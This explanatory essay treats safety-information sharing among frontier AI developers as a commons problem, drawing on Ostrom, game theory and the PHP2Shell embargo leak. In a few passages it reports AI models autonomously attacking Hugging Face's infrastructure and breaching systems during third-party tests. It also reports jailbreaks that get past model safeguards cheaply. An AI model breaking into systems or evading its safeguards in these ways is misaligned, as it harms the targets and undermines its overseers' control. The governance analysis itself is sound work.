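# Safety information sharing among frontier AI developers as a commons governance problem

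## What safety information do AI developers share, and what is a commons?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They compete hard, but each learns things about the dangers of AI that the others could use, such as how attackers get past a model's safeguards, what went wrong when a model broke into a system it should have left alone, or how a model scored on a safety test. Since 2025, leading developers have shared some of this knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Fishers and farmers have faced a comparable problem for much longer, because they depend on waters and canals that none of them owns alone. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how such groups manage a shared resource themselves, and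 she later won a Nobel prize in economics for this line of work. Whether competing AI companies could manage safety information in a similar way is a newer question.

Suppose a company's testers discover a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and use it to get help with a cyberattack that the model would normally refuse to give. The company can repair its own model, but the same prompt may well work on its rivals' models too. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), a podcast guest described jailbreaks that testers found on small open models and that also worked on frontier systems. But vulnerability varies between models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, attacked four leading models under identical conditions. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it got past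 the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. So the company cannot tell from repairing its own model which other models are vulnerable, and the rivals with the weakest defences probably need the warning most.

A developer that finds a weakness in its product can warn its rivals, tell the government or publish. Warning rivals gives them free security work and shows them where the product was weak, and publishing also informs attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as the risks that firms fear from sharing. The developer takes on these risks, while most of the benefit of a warning goes to others.

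Companies that want to share safety information also lack a common vocabulary. Anthropic has noted that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun work on a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it applies to, how easily an attacker could turn it into a weapon and how easily someone could discover it. Outsiders who find an attack also have trouble reporting it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave describes an uneven experience even for FAR.AI, which he leads and which has contacts inside many of the companies. He writes that the companies listen, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee to act.

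### Three kinds of safety information

The jailbreak is a piece of *threat intelligence*, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. It loses value quickly because a warning is of little use after the attack.

*Incident reports* describe safety incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or took a dangerous action, and near misses, in which the harm was avoided. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). More than one developer can have the same incident without the public knowing it. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that the testing firm Irregular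 told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests, and that the four companies disclosed this separately, Google last.

A *shared evaluation* is a safety test for which developers share methods, results or access to models. According to AI CERTs, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged test suites in June and July 2025, and each tested the other's models. Unlike a warning or an incident report, a shared evaluation can reveal a problem before an attacker or accident does.

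### Sharing, reporting and response

Information also travels by different routes, which people tend to confuse. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities by their purpose, timing and direction of information flow.

Information sharing is continuous and doesn't depend on a particular event. Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings in several directions so that all of them can learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting happens after an event, when a developer notifies a designated authority within a fixed period, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. The information flows only from company to authority, so that the authority can oversee the industry. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage in real time. The company's own technical, legal and security staff lead it, and they bring in outside investigators or government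 agencies if they need them.

The jailbreak could involve all three. The company warns its rivals when it finds the prompt (sharing). A criminal then uses the prompt to cause harm so serious that the law requires a notice to a regulator (reporting), while engineers are still trying to block the criminal's access (response).

Developers can share an account of an incident in more than one way. The Frontier Model Forum wants formal reports only for events above a clear threshold, with near misses and odd signals shared through voluntary channels. It argues that broad reporting duties would obscure serious cases among trivial ones, and that companies would volunteer less if taking part in a sharing group could itself trigger a duty to report. It adds that deadlines should leave time for analysis, and that legally requiring reports does not provide the staff to act on them. The worry about discouraging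 volunteers is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have their own reasons to prefer narrow duties. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

A commons is a resource that a group uses or supplies together, along with the group's rules for managing it. Many readers still associate the word with disaster, largely because of *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the biologist Hardin (1968) argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." His example was a pasture that anyone can use. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 3 worth of damage, spread evenly. The owner's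 share of the damage is 0.3, leaving a gain of 0.7, but the group as a whole loses 2. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all add animals until the grass is gone.

Hardin's main subject was population growth, and his remedies were ownership or compulsion. He wrote that a nation could sell its overcrowded parks, or keep them public and ration entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. No one can fence air or water, so he called for coercive laws or taxes to control pollution. He wanted the coercion to be "mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, a phrase his followers often left out. By the time Ostrom wrote, some scholars held that only state control could save a shared resource and others held that only private property could, and she pointed out that they could not both be right.

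She accepted the herders' arithmetic but rejected the assumption that herders cannot change the rules they live under. She made the point with a series of small games between two herders. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and his neighbour loses 1. Overgrazing therefore earns a herder one unit more whatever his neighbour does (11 rather than 10, or 0 rather than −1), so both overgraze and end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

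If a government fines overgrazers 2 and officials always fine the right person, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour earns 9 instead of 11. Restraint earns 10, so the problem disappears. But if officials miss 30% of overgrazers and wrongly fine 30% of restrained herders, restraint earns 9.4 on average and overgrazing earns 9.6. Both herders then overgraze and pay fines on top, which leaves them worse off than with no government. In this game, the fines help only if officials are right more than 75% of the time. Splitting the meadow in two is also difficult, because rain may fall on one half this year and the other half next year. Fisheries can't be divided with fences because fish move.

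Ostrom added an option that both camps had overlooked. The herders negotiate their own contract, which takes effect only if both agree, and pay someone to enforce it. The contract is worth making as long as each herder's share of the enforcement cost is below 10, which is what each gains from having a healthy meadow instead of a ruined one. Because the herders know the meadow and see each other every day, they can set sensible limits and notice cheating more easily than a distant official could. Ostrom did not think this always works. Users sometimes misjudge the resource or stop watching each other, and her book includes fisheries and irrigation projects where self-government failed or never developed.

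Ostrom's first real example was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had come to blows in the early 1970s over the best spots. Over more than a decade of trial and error they worked out a rota. Each September they list the usable sites and draw lots for them. Every day until January each boat moves one site to the east, and from January to May the boats move west, so everyone gets a turn at the good places. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will be found there by the fisher assigned to it that day. The fishers have settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. No one owns the sea there and no official runs the rota. Nearly two decades later, in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Ostrom (2009) still drew only the modest general lesson that private property enforced by outside authorities is not always necessary or best.

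### Four types of goods

Economists sort goods into four types based on how hard it is to keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Pastures and fisheries belong to one of these types.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: fishery, irrigation system, forest | Public good: national defence, weather forecast, knowledge |
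| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: food, clothing | Club good: theatre, private club |

Goods vary in how much one person's use leaves less for others, and in how easily people can be kept from using them. A theatre can admit one more person without displacing anyone until it is full. Goods that are hard to keep people from using attract free riders, members that benefit from what others contribute but contribute nothing themselves.

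The type of good does not determine who owns it. A fishery is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a state, a company, a village or nobody. Hardin's pasture belonged to nobody in particular and had no rules, which makes it a poor model of the village commons that Ostrom studied. He came close to conceding this in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, where he limited his claim of inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged" commons. Ostrom could largely have accepted that claim.

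### Ostrom's eight design principles

Ostrom compared irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines with mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan to find out what good management consists of. Some had lasted for centuries. Their rules differed too much for any single rule to explain why they had survived, so she looked for broader features. She found seven that the long-lasting systems had in common and an eighth in the larger ones.

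1. *Clear boundaries.* Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In Valencia the right to canal water belongs to particular plots of land, and other plots have none.
2. *Rules that fit.* The rules suit local conditions, and what members take is in line with what they put in. Spanish irrigators ration water more tightly where it is scarcer, and those who receive the most pay the most.
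3. *Collective choice.* Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two Valencian canals met in a monastery to draw up their own regulations.
4. *Monitoring.* The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. A Valencian farmer waiting for water watches the farmer whose gate is open.
5. *Graduated sanctions.* Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of a breach. Philippine irrigation associations fine members who miss a work day, and some can expel a persistent offender.
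6. *Conflict resolution.* Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply close to home. Valencia's water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, without lawyers.
7. *Recognition of the right to organise.* Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. The fishers of Alanya deposit their list of sites with the mayor and the local police each year, and the officials accept it.
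8. *Nested enterprises.* In a large system, small bodies work inside larger ones. Nine Philippine irrigation associations each run their own canals and belong to a federation that looks after the works they share.

The principles support one another. A farmer does not want to be the only one who waits his turn for water. As Ostrom reconstructs his promise, he will follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as his neighbours do the same. He therefore has a selfish reason to watch them, because he needs to know whether they are following the rules. A small fine shows the offender that cheats get caught and reassures everybody else, without making an enemy of a neighbour who broke a rule once in a bad year.

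Records from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation system much like Valencia's, suggest how well this could work. In the fifteenth century its guards issued more than one fine a day, often of only a few pennies. Ostrom compared about 200 recorded cases of illegal water-taking in a year with some 25,000 opportunities, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards caught only one theft in four, farmers would have stolen water at about 3% of their opportunities.

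Ostrom called her list speculative and would not yet say that any of the principles was necessary. She had picked these cases because they had lasted, so later researchers had to test the list more widely. The communities she studied also shared advantages that are not on the list. Their populations were stable, and families expected their grandchildren to farm the same plots. A farmer who cheated his neighbors would have to live beside them for the rest of his life. None of the groups had large differences in wealth, skill or ethnicity that could have divided it.

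## Is safety information a commons, and why do rivals withhold it?

One developer can share a warning about a jailbreak with another and still have it, whereas a fish that one boat catches is gone for every other boat. Levine, in a chapter of a book on knowledge as a commons, credits Thomas Jefferson with the point: "he who receives an idea from me, receives instruction himself without lessening mine." Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, welcomes comparisons between knowledge and older commons but insists that they differ fundamentally.

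The main objection to treating safety information as a commons is that reading a warning doesn't use it up. A warning is a club good if it circulates only among members of the Frontier Model Forum, and a public good if it is posted on a public website. In neither case is it a common-pool resource like the fishery at Alanya, where fishers needed a rota. The objection is right about the information itself, but a warning stays useful only while certain other things last, and developers can collectively deplete those.

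### What can run out

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software usually tells the people who can fix it, and everyone involved agrees to an embargo, which means keeping the flaw secret until the repair is ready. Each person who learns of the flaw can help with the repair but can also leak it. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it before the embargo ends, the chance that it stays secret is about 90% with ten people and only about 60% with fifty.

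An embargo on two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites, failed publicly in October 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at Calif, a security company, used AI to help build working attacks and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Those who knew about the two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were supposed to stay silent until Thursday 22 October.

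News of the embargoed PHP flaws leaked on 20 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous forum post that soon disappeared, but screenshots had already spread on social media. A picture of the attack tool also leaked, and then the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released its fixes a day early. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user said they had not known about the restrictions.

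Chainguard, a software company that knew about the vulnerabilities, shipped fixes before the embargo lifted. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the reports do not hold up and that the decision was wrong. Either way, Chainguard was in much the same position as Hardin's herder. Its customers benefited from an early fix, while everyone who depended on the secret shared the risk that the fix would reveal it.

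The damage from the leak is harder to judge. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempted attacks to 17 October and reported that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. If that is right, some attackers knew the secret before the leak, and an orderly release would also have set off a rush of attacks. Attackers reached password data and the secrets behind two-step logins at a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). But Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

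The leak's effect on the defenders is better documented. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how some organisations shut down their websites as a precaution. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of what people needed to know to protect themselves. People kept sharing one software setting as the fix and didn't mention the stopgap that would have helped. Developers whose models share a jailbreak similarly depend on each other's silence, since a developer that publishes as soon as it has repaired its own model may show attackers how to get into the others.

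Members can also use up analysts' attention. If a shared team can assess 40 reports a week and members send 100, 60 go unread. A member that reports every oddity to look cooperative therefore delays work on everyone else's warnings. This is overuse in Ostrom's sense, and it is why the Frontier Model Forum complains that trivial reports hide serious ones.

Trust fits the idea of a commons less exactly, because members don't use it up by relying on it, and it may even grow with use. But a single breach can destroy it for everybody. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, recount that in January 2003 Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing the company's reports to outsiders. The company believed that potential competitors had received them, and it stopped dealing with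 CERT.

Developers also share a reputation. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a *reputation commons*. If customers, voters and regulators can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, an accident at one firm lowers their confidence in every firm. The careless firm keeps what it saved by cutting corners and bears only part of the damage. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a 2002 report in which IT executives worried more about security breaches damaging trust in online business than about the direct financial losses.

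Developers that share a reputation have a selfish reason to help each other avoid accidents, but that reason weakens as outsiders get better at telling them apart. Public rankings like FAR.AI's show whose safeguards failed, so customers can move to a developer with stronger safeguards, which may then gain from its rival's failures.

### A resource that people have to supply

Overuse can exhaust secrecy and attention, but the bigger difficulty with safety information is that developers contribute too little of it. Hess and Ostrom (2007) took up this kind of problem in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*. They defined a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, in which each member's interest conflicts with the group's. The resource doesn't have to shrink with use to fit this definition. They accepted that most knowledge is "relatively nonsubtractive"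 and that useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. They thought the threats to it were enclosure behind legal or commercial barriers, pollution with bad material, and failure to maintain it.

*Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) distinguishes three things that people conflate when they talk about information. For a jailbreak, the idea is the understanding of why the attack works, the artifact is the written report, and the facility is the secure channel and the staff who handle the report. Any number of people can hold the idea at once, but the facility can become congested.

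The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg developed the approach further in *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014). Fish breed without any rules, but people have to produce knowledge, so the rules of a knowledge commons have to give members reasons to create and contribute it. Limits on use may matter much less. The rules also help determine what the resource is. If members agree to share only attacks on their models, the group will have a different stock of knowledge than if they also shared their failed tests.

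The PHP flaws illustrate undersupply as well as lost secrecy. Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation had found one of the flaws in 2024 but stalled for months, and that the foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to fund its security work. All of those companies needed the work done, but each could hope that others would pay for it.

Hess and Ostrom pointed out in 2003 that founding an organisation to solve the problem only moves it to another level. Rules, and checking that members obey them, are themselves public goods for the group, since a member benefits from them even if it did nothing to provide them. A developer can therefore free-ride on other developers' reports, their work organising the exchange, and their monitoring.

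### What a report costs its author

The most obvious risk of sharing is legal, because a frank account of an incident may later help a regulator or a plaintiff. Gal-Or and Ghose mention firms' fears that freedom-of-information requests could make public what they had told the government, and that they could face liability even for information shared in good faith.

Bad publicity can harm a company more than the incident itself. The online retailer Egghead.com suffered a customer backlash after hackers attacked it in 2000, and Gal-Or and Ghose say this contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. A confidential report to rivals carries less of this risk than a public one, but it informs the companies that would gain most from a leak.

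A report can also give away a competitive advantage. If it explains how testers found a weakness, rivals get a method that the report's author paid to develop, and they can spend the money they save on making their own models more capable.

Sharing safety information can also harm the public. A precise account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack shows others how to do the same. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call a broader form of this problem "safety-capability entanglement". Some safety research makes models more capable, and some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work, so sharing them can spread abilities that have military uses. A developer that withholds a finding therefore isn't necessarily being selfish, though selfish developers can use these risks as an excuse.

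### A game with five developers

A simple game shows how these costs can stop developers from sharing even when all of them would be better off if they all shared. Suppose five developers each learn something about safety every month. Writing and sending a report lowers the author's payoff by 3, counting all the costs above, and raises the payoff of each of the other four by 1. Each report therefore gives the group a net gain of 1. Each developer's payoff depends on whether it shares and on how many of the others do.

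| Other developers that share | Result if it shares | Result if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

Each developer nets 1 if all five share and 0 if none does. A lone withholder gets 4, because it receives four reports and writes none. In every row, withholding yields 3 more than sharing. A developer that plays only once will therefore withhold, no matter what it expects the others to do, and all five end up with 0. This is the same dilemma the herders face, but over contributing reports rather than adding cattle.

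Developers meet more than once, however. Suppose they play every month with no fixed end, everyone notices a missing report immediately, and after a single breach nobody ever shares again. A developer then chooses between gaining 4 this month with nothing afterwards and gaining 1 every month. Its choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value to it today of a gain of 1 next month. Sharing forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 4 only if δ is at least 3/4.

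A stable company easily meets this condition. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a monthly discount factor above 0.99. But δ also includes the chance that the game continues. If a developer sees a one-in-three chance each month that the group will break up, or that one company will pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others, its δ is at most 0.67 and it will withhold. Developers could therefore stop sharing because they believe the race is nearly over, even if they are as patient as before.

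The threshold, here 3/4, is the cost of a report divided by what a developer receives from all the others. Halving the cost to 1.5 lowers the threshold to 3/8, and so does doubling the number of other developers from four to eight. Legal protection and simple reporting forms could reduce the cost. Recruiting more developers would also lower the threshold, but each new member is one more that can leak a secret.

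The threat to stop sharing after a breach is weaker than it looks, because carrying it out would end the four honest developers' gains along with the cheat's. Sharing only among themselves would also leave them with no net gain, since each would receive three reports and give up 3 to write its own. They therefore have good reason to forgive the cheat, and a developer that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Repetition also doesn't guarantee that sharing ever begins, since five developers that all expect silence will all stay silent. And real developers see only the reports that arrive, so they may not notice a missing one for a long time, if at all.

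### What economists have proved about sharing

In the 1990s the US government began encouraging companies in the same sector to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) to pool security warnings. Two teams of economists then asked whether companies would use them.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose their security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and their expected loss from a breach. When one firm shares information, the other gets part of the benefit of the first firm's spending. In their simplest case, a unit of spending that spills over protects the recipient as much as a unit of its own spending.

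Suppose each of two firms would spend 10 on security if it were alone, and each passes on half of what it learns. Each then spends about 6.7 and gets another 3.3 from its partner, so both have the same protection as before at two-thirds of the cost. In other cases, security can rise or fall. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a firm responds to its partner's help by cutting its spending from 1.70 to 1.56. Its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, but its total costs still fall. They prove more generally that both firms are better off if someone can enforce sharing at no cost.

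They also proved that if each firm chooses how much to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. Unlike in the five-developer game, sharing costs the firm that shares nothing directly. It loses through its partner's reaction, because a partner that receives more can spend less and then has less to pass back. In the example above, if one firm stops sharing while its partner continues, the partner has to spend 10. Half of that spills over, so the firm that stopped needs to spend only 5. The partner gets nothing in return and has no reason to keep sharing, so both end up spending 10 again.

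A firm may also profit when hackers breach its rival. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out this even plainer motive to show that sharing can fail without it. The little evidence they had fitted their pessimism. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% told an ISAC. They proposed charging each member for the other members' actual losses and paying it back a fixed sum, so that each would care about the others' security as much as its own. The organiser would need to know every member's losses and how well its defences work, which would be difficult for an ISAC and probably harder for an AI industry body.

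Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm, because news of its breaches may leak and drive customers away. But it also makes customers more confident in the rival's product, so the rival can raise its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. The firms share partly to soften their price competition.

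This is why competition can favour sharing. The more closely the two products substitute for each other, the harder the firms would otherwise compete on price, and the more they gain by easing that competition. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing rises with substitutability and with the size of the firms. They also found that when one firm shares or invests more, the other does the same, and that a firm that publicly commits first leads its rival to do more than it would if both had moved at the same time.

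All of this holds only if sharing by one firm makes customers more willing to buy from the other. If it makes them less willing, the firms share nothing. Even when it makes them more willing, the firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the level that would be best for society, customers included, is higher still. The firms also gain partly through higher prices, and Gal-Or and Ghose warn that an exchange that helped its members collude on prices could leave the public worse off.

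Leading AI developers are large and sell similar products, which on this model should favour sharing. It is less clear that they meet the model's crucial condition. A bank choosing between two AI systems may not know that their developers exchange warnings, and developers compete at least as much over capability as over price. Both economic models also leave out harm to outsiders. If an AI system helps someone attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on people other than the developer and its customers, so the gap between what developers choose to share and what the public needs is probably wider than either model implies.

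### Safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues examine AI safety as a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Markets undersupply safety because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only some of the benefit. On this view, safety knowledge should be available to everybody, including countries that use AI but do not build it, and governments have a strong reason to pay for it.

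Treating safety information as a public good also suggests a way out of the five-developer game. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. None of the five developers is in that position, because its own report brings it only a cost. A government that cared about all five would be, because it could pay a developer 3 to write a report and count a benefit of 4. Blomquist and colleagues expect that great powers might act this way out of self-interest, for example by setting and enforcing safety standards, but they warn that powers acting separately could also speed up the race between them.

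They themselves have reservations about the framing. Calling safety everyone's responsibility can let the few companies and states that control frontier AI avoid responsibility. A commons is better because it has defined members with obligations to each other. Its weakness is that non-members may bear the risks without any say in the rules.

The two readings also fit the same warning at different times. While a jailbreak still works, giving everyone access to the warning would help attackers, so there is a good case for sharing it only among the developers that can repair their models. Once they have repaired them, that case is much weaker, and smaller developers, university researchers and other governments could learn from the warning without reducing what the members can learn from it.

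## How strong is the evidence for Ostrom's principles?

The long-lasting communities Ostrom studied can illustrate her principles but can't test them. Researchers have tested the principles by comparing successes with failures in the field and by paying volunteers to share a resource in a laboratory.

### Canals and fishing grounds

In Valencia, the rules for taking water depend on how much there is. When water is plentiful, farmers take what they want. In an ordinary dry season, the farmers along a canal irrigate in a fixed order. Each may take what his crops need when the water reaches him, but he may not waste it. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get water first.

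The fixed order makes it easy for farmers to watch each other, because the next in line is probably nearby and has the most to lose if a gate stays open too long. The communities also hire guards, who keep part of the fines. Disputes go to judges who are also farmers. According to FAO, the United Nations food agency, the users of each canal elect a juror, called a syndic, to the water court.

Historians have since corrected parts of Ostrom's account. The irrigators' meeting of 1435, which she treated as a turning point, was a routine meeting whose minutes happened to survive. She also assumed that practices had changed little in a thousand years. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, called for an update. These corrections weaken her claim of continuity more than her explanation of why farmers obey the rules.

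Berkes (1986), in *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem*, recorded 45 small boats in the fishery at Alanya, where fishers draw lots for sites. Kaivanto (2018) used game theory to show when fishers will respect such a lottery without penalties. Suppose a boat earns 10 at a good site and 6 at a poor one, and two boats at the same site split the catch. A fisher who drew the poor site would get only 5 by intruding on the good one, so he stays where he is. If the good site were worth 14, intruding would earn him 7, and the fishers would need a penalty to deter him.

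Fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, also in Turkey, never established effective rules. Both places had too many boats, and the cost of competing for fish consumed the profits. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom describes how trawlers and small boats at Bodrum fought over the same waters while officials failed to keep the trawlers away from the shore. Alanya had a smaller and more uniform fleet, so the comparison can't show whether its rules or its easier circumstances explain its success.

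### Playing for money

Experiments can separate the effects of agreements from those of penalties. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested the two separately and together in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Ostrom (1999) summarised the results in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*.

In each round, eight people received either 10 or 25 tokens each. A token in a safe investment paid 5 cents. A token in the common pool paid 23 cents, minus a quarter of a cent for every token in the pool. The group earned the most when the pool held 36 tokens, each paying 14 cents. But one more token would then earn its owner over 12 cents, after subtracting the loss on the owner's other tokens, and cost the other seven players about 8 cents in total. Players who consider only their own earnings keep adding tokens until the pool holds 64 and each token pays 7 cents.

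The yields below are the group's profit from the pool above the safe return, as a share of the highest possible profit. If group members act only out of self-interest, the predicted yield is about 40%.

| What players could do | Yield with 10 tokens each | Yield with 25 tokens each | Yield with 25 tokens, after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest without talking | 37% | −3% | — |
| Talk before every round | Close to 100% | 62% | — |
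| Fine each other without talking | — | 39% | No gain from fining |
| Talk once, then fine each other | — | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on their own rules and fines | — | 93% | About 90% |

Players with 10 tokens each broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 opportunities (5%), although they invested anonymously and learned only the group's total. In theory, talking should have made no difference, because nobody could enforce a promise. When the total was too high, the players scolded the unknown cheat, and this was often enough to correct the problem. With 25 tokens each, they had a greater temptation to cheat and broke their agreements 13% of the time.

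Players paid between 5 and 20 cents to fine others between 10 and 80 cents, although theory also predicts that no one will pay to punish someone else. They did this so often that the costs wiped out the gains. Some players who had been fined took revenge on those who had invested little, whom they suspected of imposing the fine. Punishment worked much better after a discussion.

The best results came from players who wrote their own rules. Four of six experienced groups agreed on a joint investment and a level of fines, and they broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The two groups that made no such agreement earned 56% of the maximum. However, the groups chose for themselves whether to make an agreement, so the four that did may have contained more cooperative people.

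*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar pattern from a later experiment by a team that included Ostrom. Participants moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens. Talking to each other raised their harvests, but costly fines did not. Ostrom's players also never punished a cheat by permanently ending cooperation. In the five-developer game, the threat of that punishment is what sustains sharing.

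These experiments tested only talk and penalties. Paterson (2023) tested all eight principles in an adapted version of the board game Catan. In three groups, the shared resource almost always collapsed without the principles but not with them. This result is encouraging, but three groups playing a board game are a very small test.

### Counting successes and failures

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) provides the broadest field evidence, covering 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. Each study was scored from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means that much of the criticism came from theory rather than fieldwork. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97,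 slightly more than the others, so the support does not seem to come from researchers finding what they were looking for.

Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases and split three of the principles into two parts each. The table includes only cases with a clear outcome and enough information about the feature.

| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
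| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors of some kind | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
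| Recognition of the right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Who the monitors answer to seems to matter more than whether there are any. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that both had guards. At Jylachitti, the villagers paid the guards and supervised their work. At Dhulkhel, the local authorities paid the guards instead, the villagers did not supervise them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. Of the principles, nested enterprises had the weakest link with success, and that link narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

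Counting features one at a time can mislead because they tend to occur together, so Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) looked at combinations in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*. They recoded 69 of the same cases under a stricter definition of success, which required users to sustain the resource and avoid conflict and mistrust. Successes had an average of 8.7 of the 11 features, compared with 4.3 for failures. Rules suited to local conditions often appeared alongside benefits proportional to contributions in successes, but very rarely in failures. Success was even more likely when graduated sanctions were also present, perhaps because people accept penalties more readily when they think the underlying rules are fair.

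The best combination of principles also depended on the resource. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for forests and canals.

This evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and 12 of the 20 fisheries had no information on graduated sanctions. When Baggio and colleagues treated all features with missing data as absent, and then as present, they found different combinations of principles linked to success. They also drew their cases from the earlier review, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

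### Criticisms and replies

Both reviews include many failures, which partly answers the complaint that Ostrom studied only institutions that survived. But researchers choose which communities to write about, and Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, noted that reviews had left a gap in the evidence on young institutions. That gap matters here because AI industry bodies are only a few years old.

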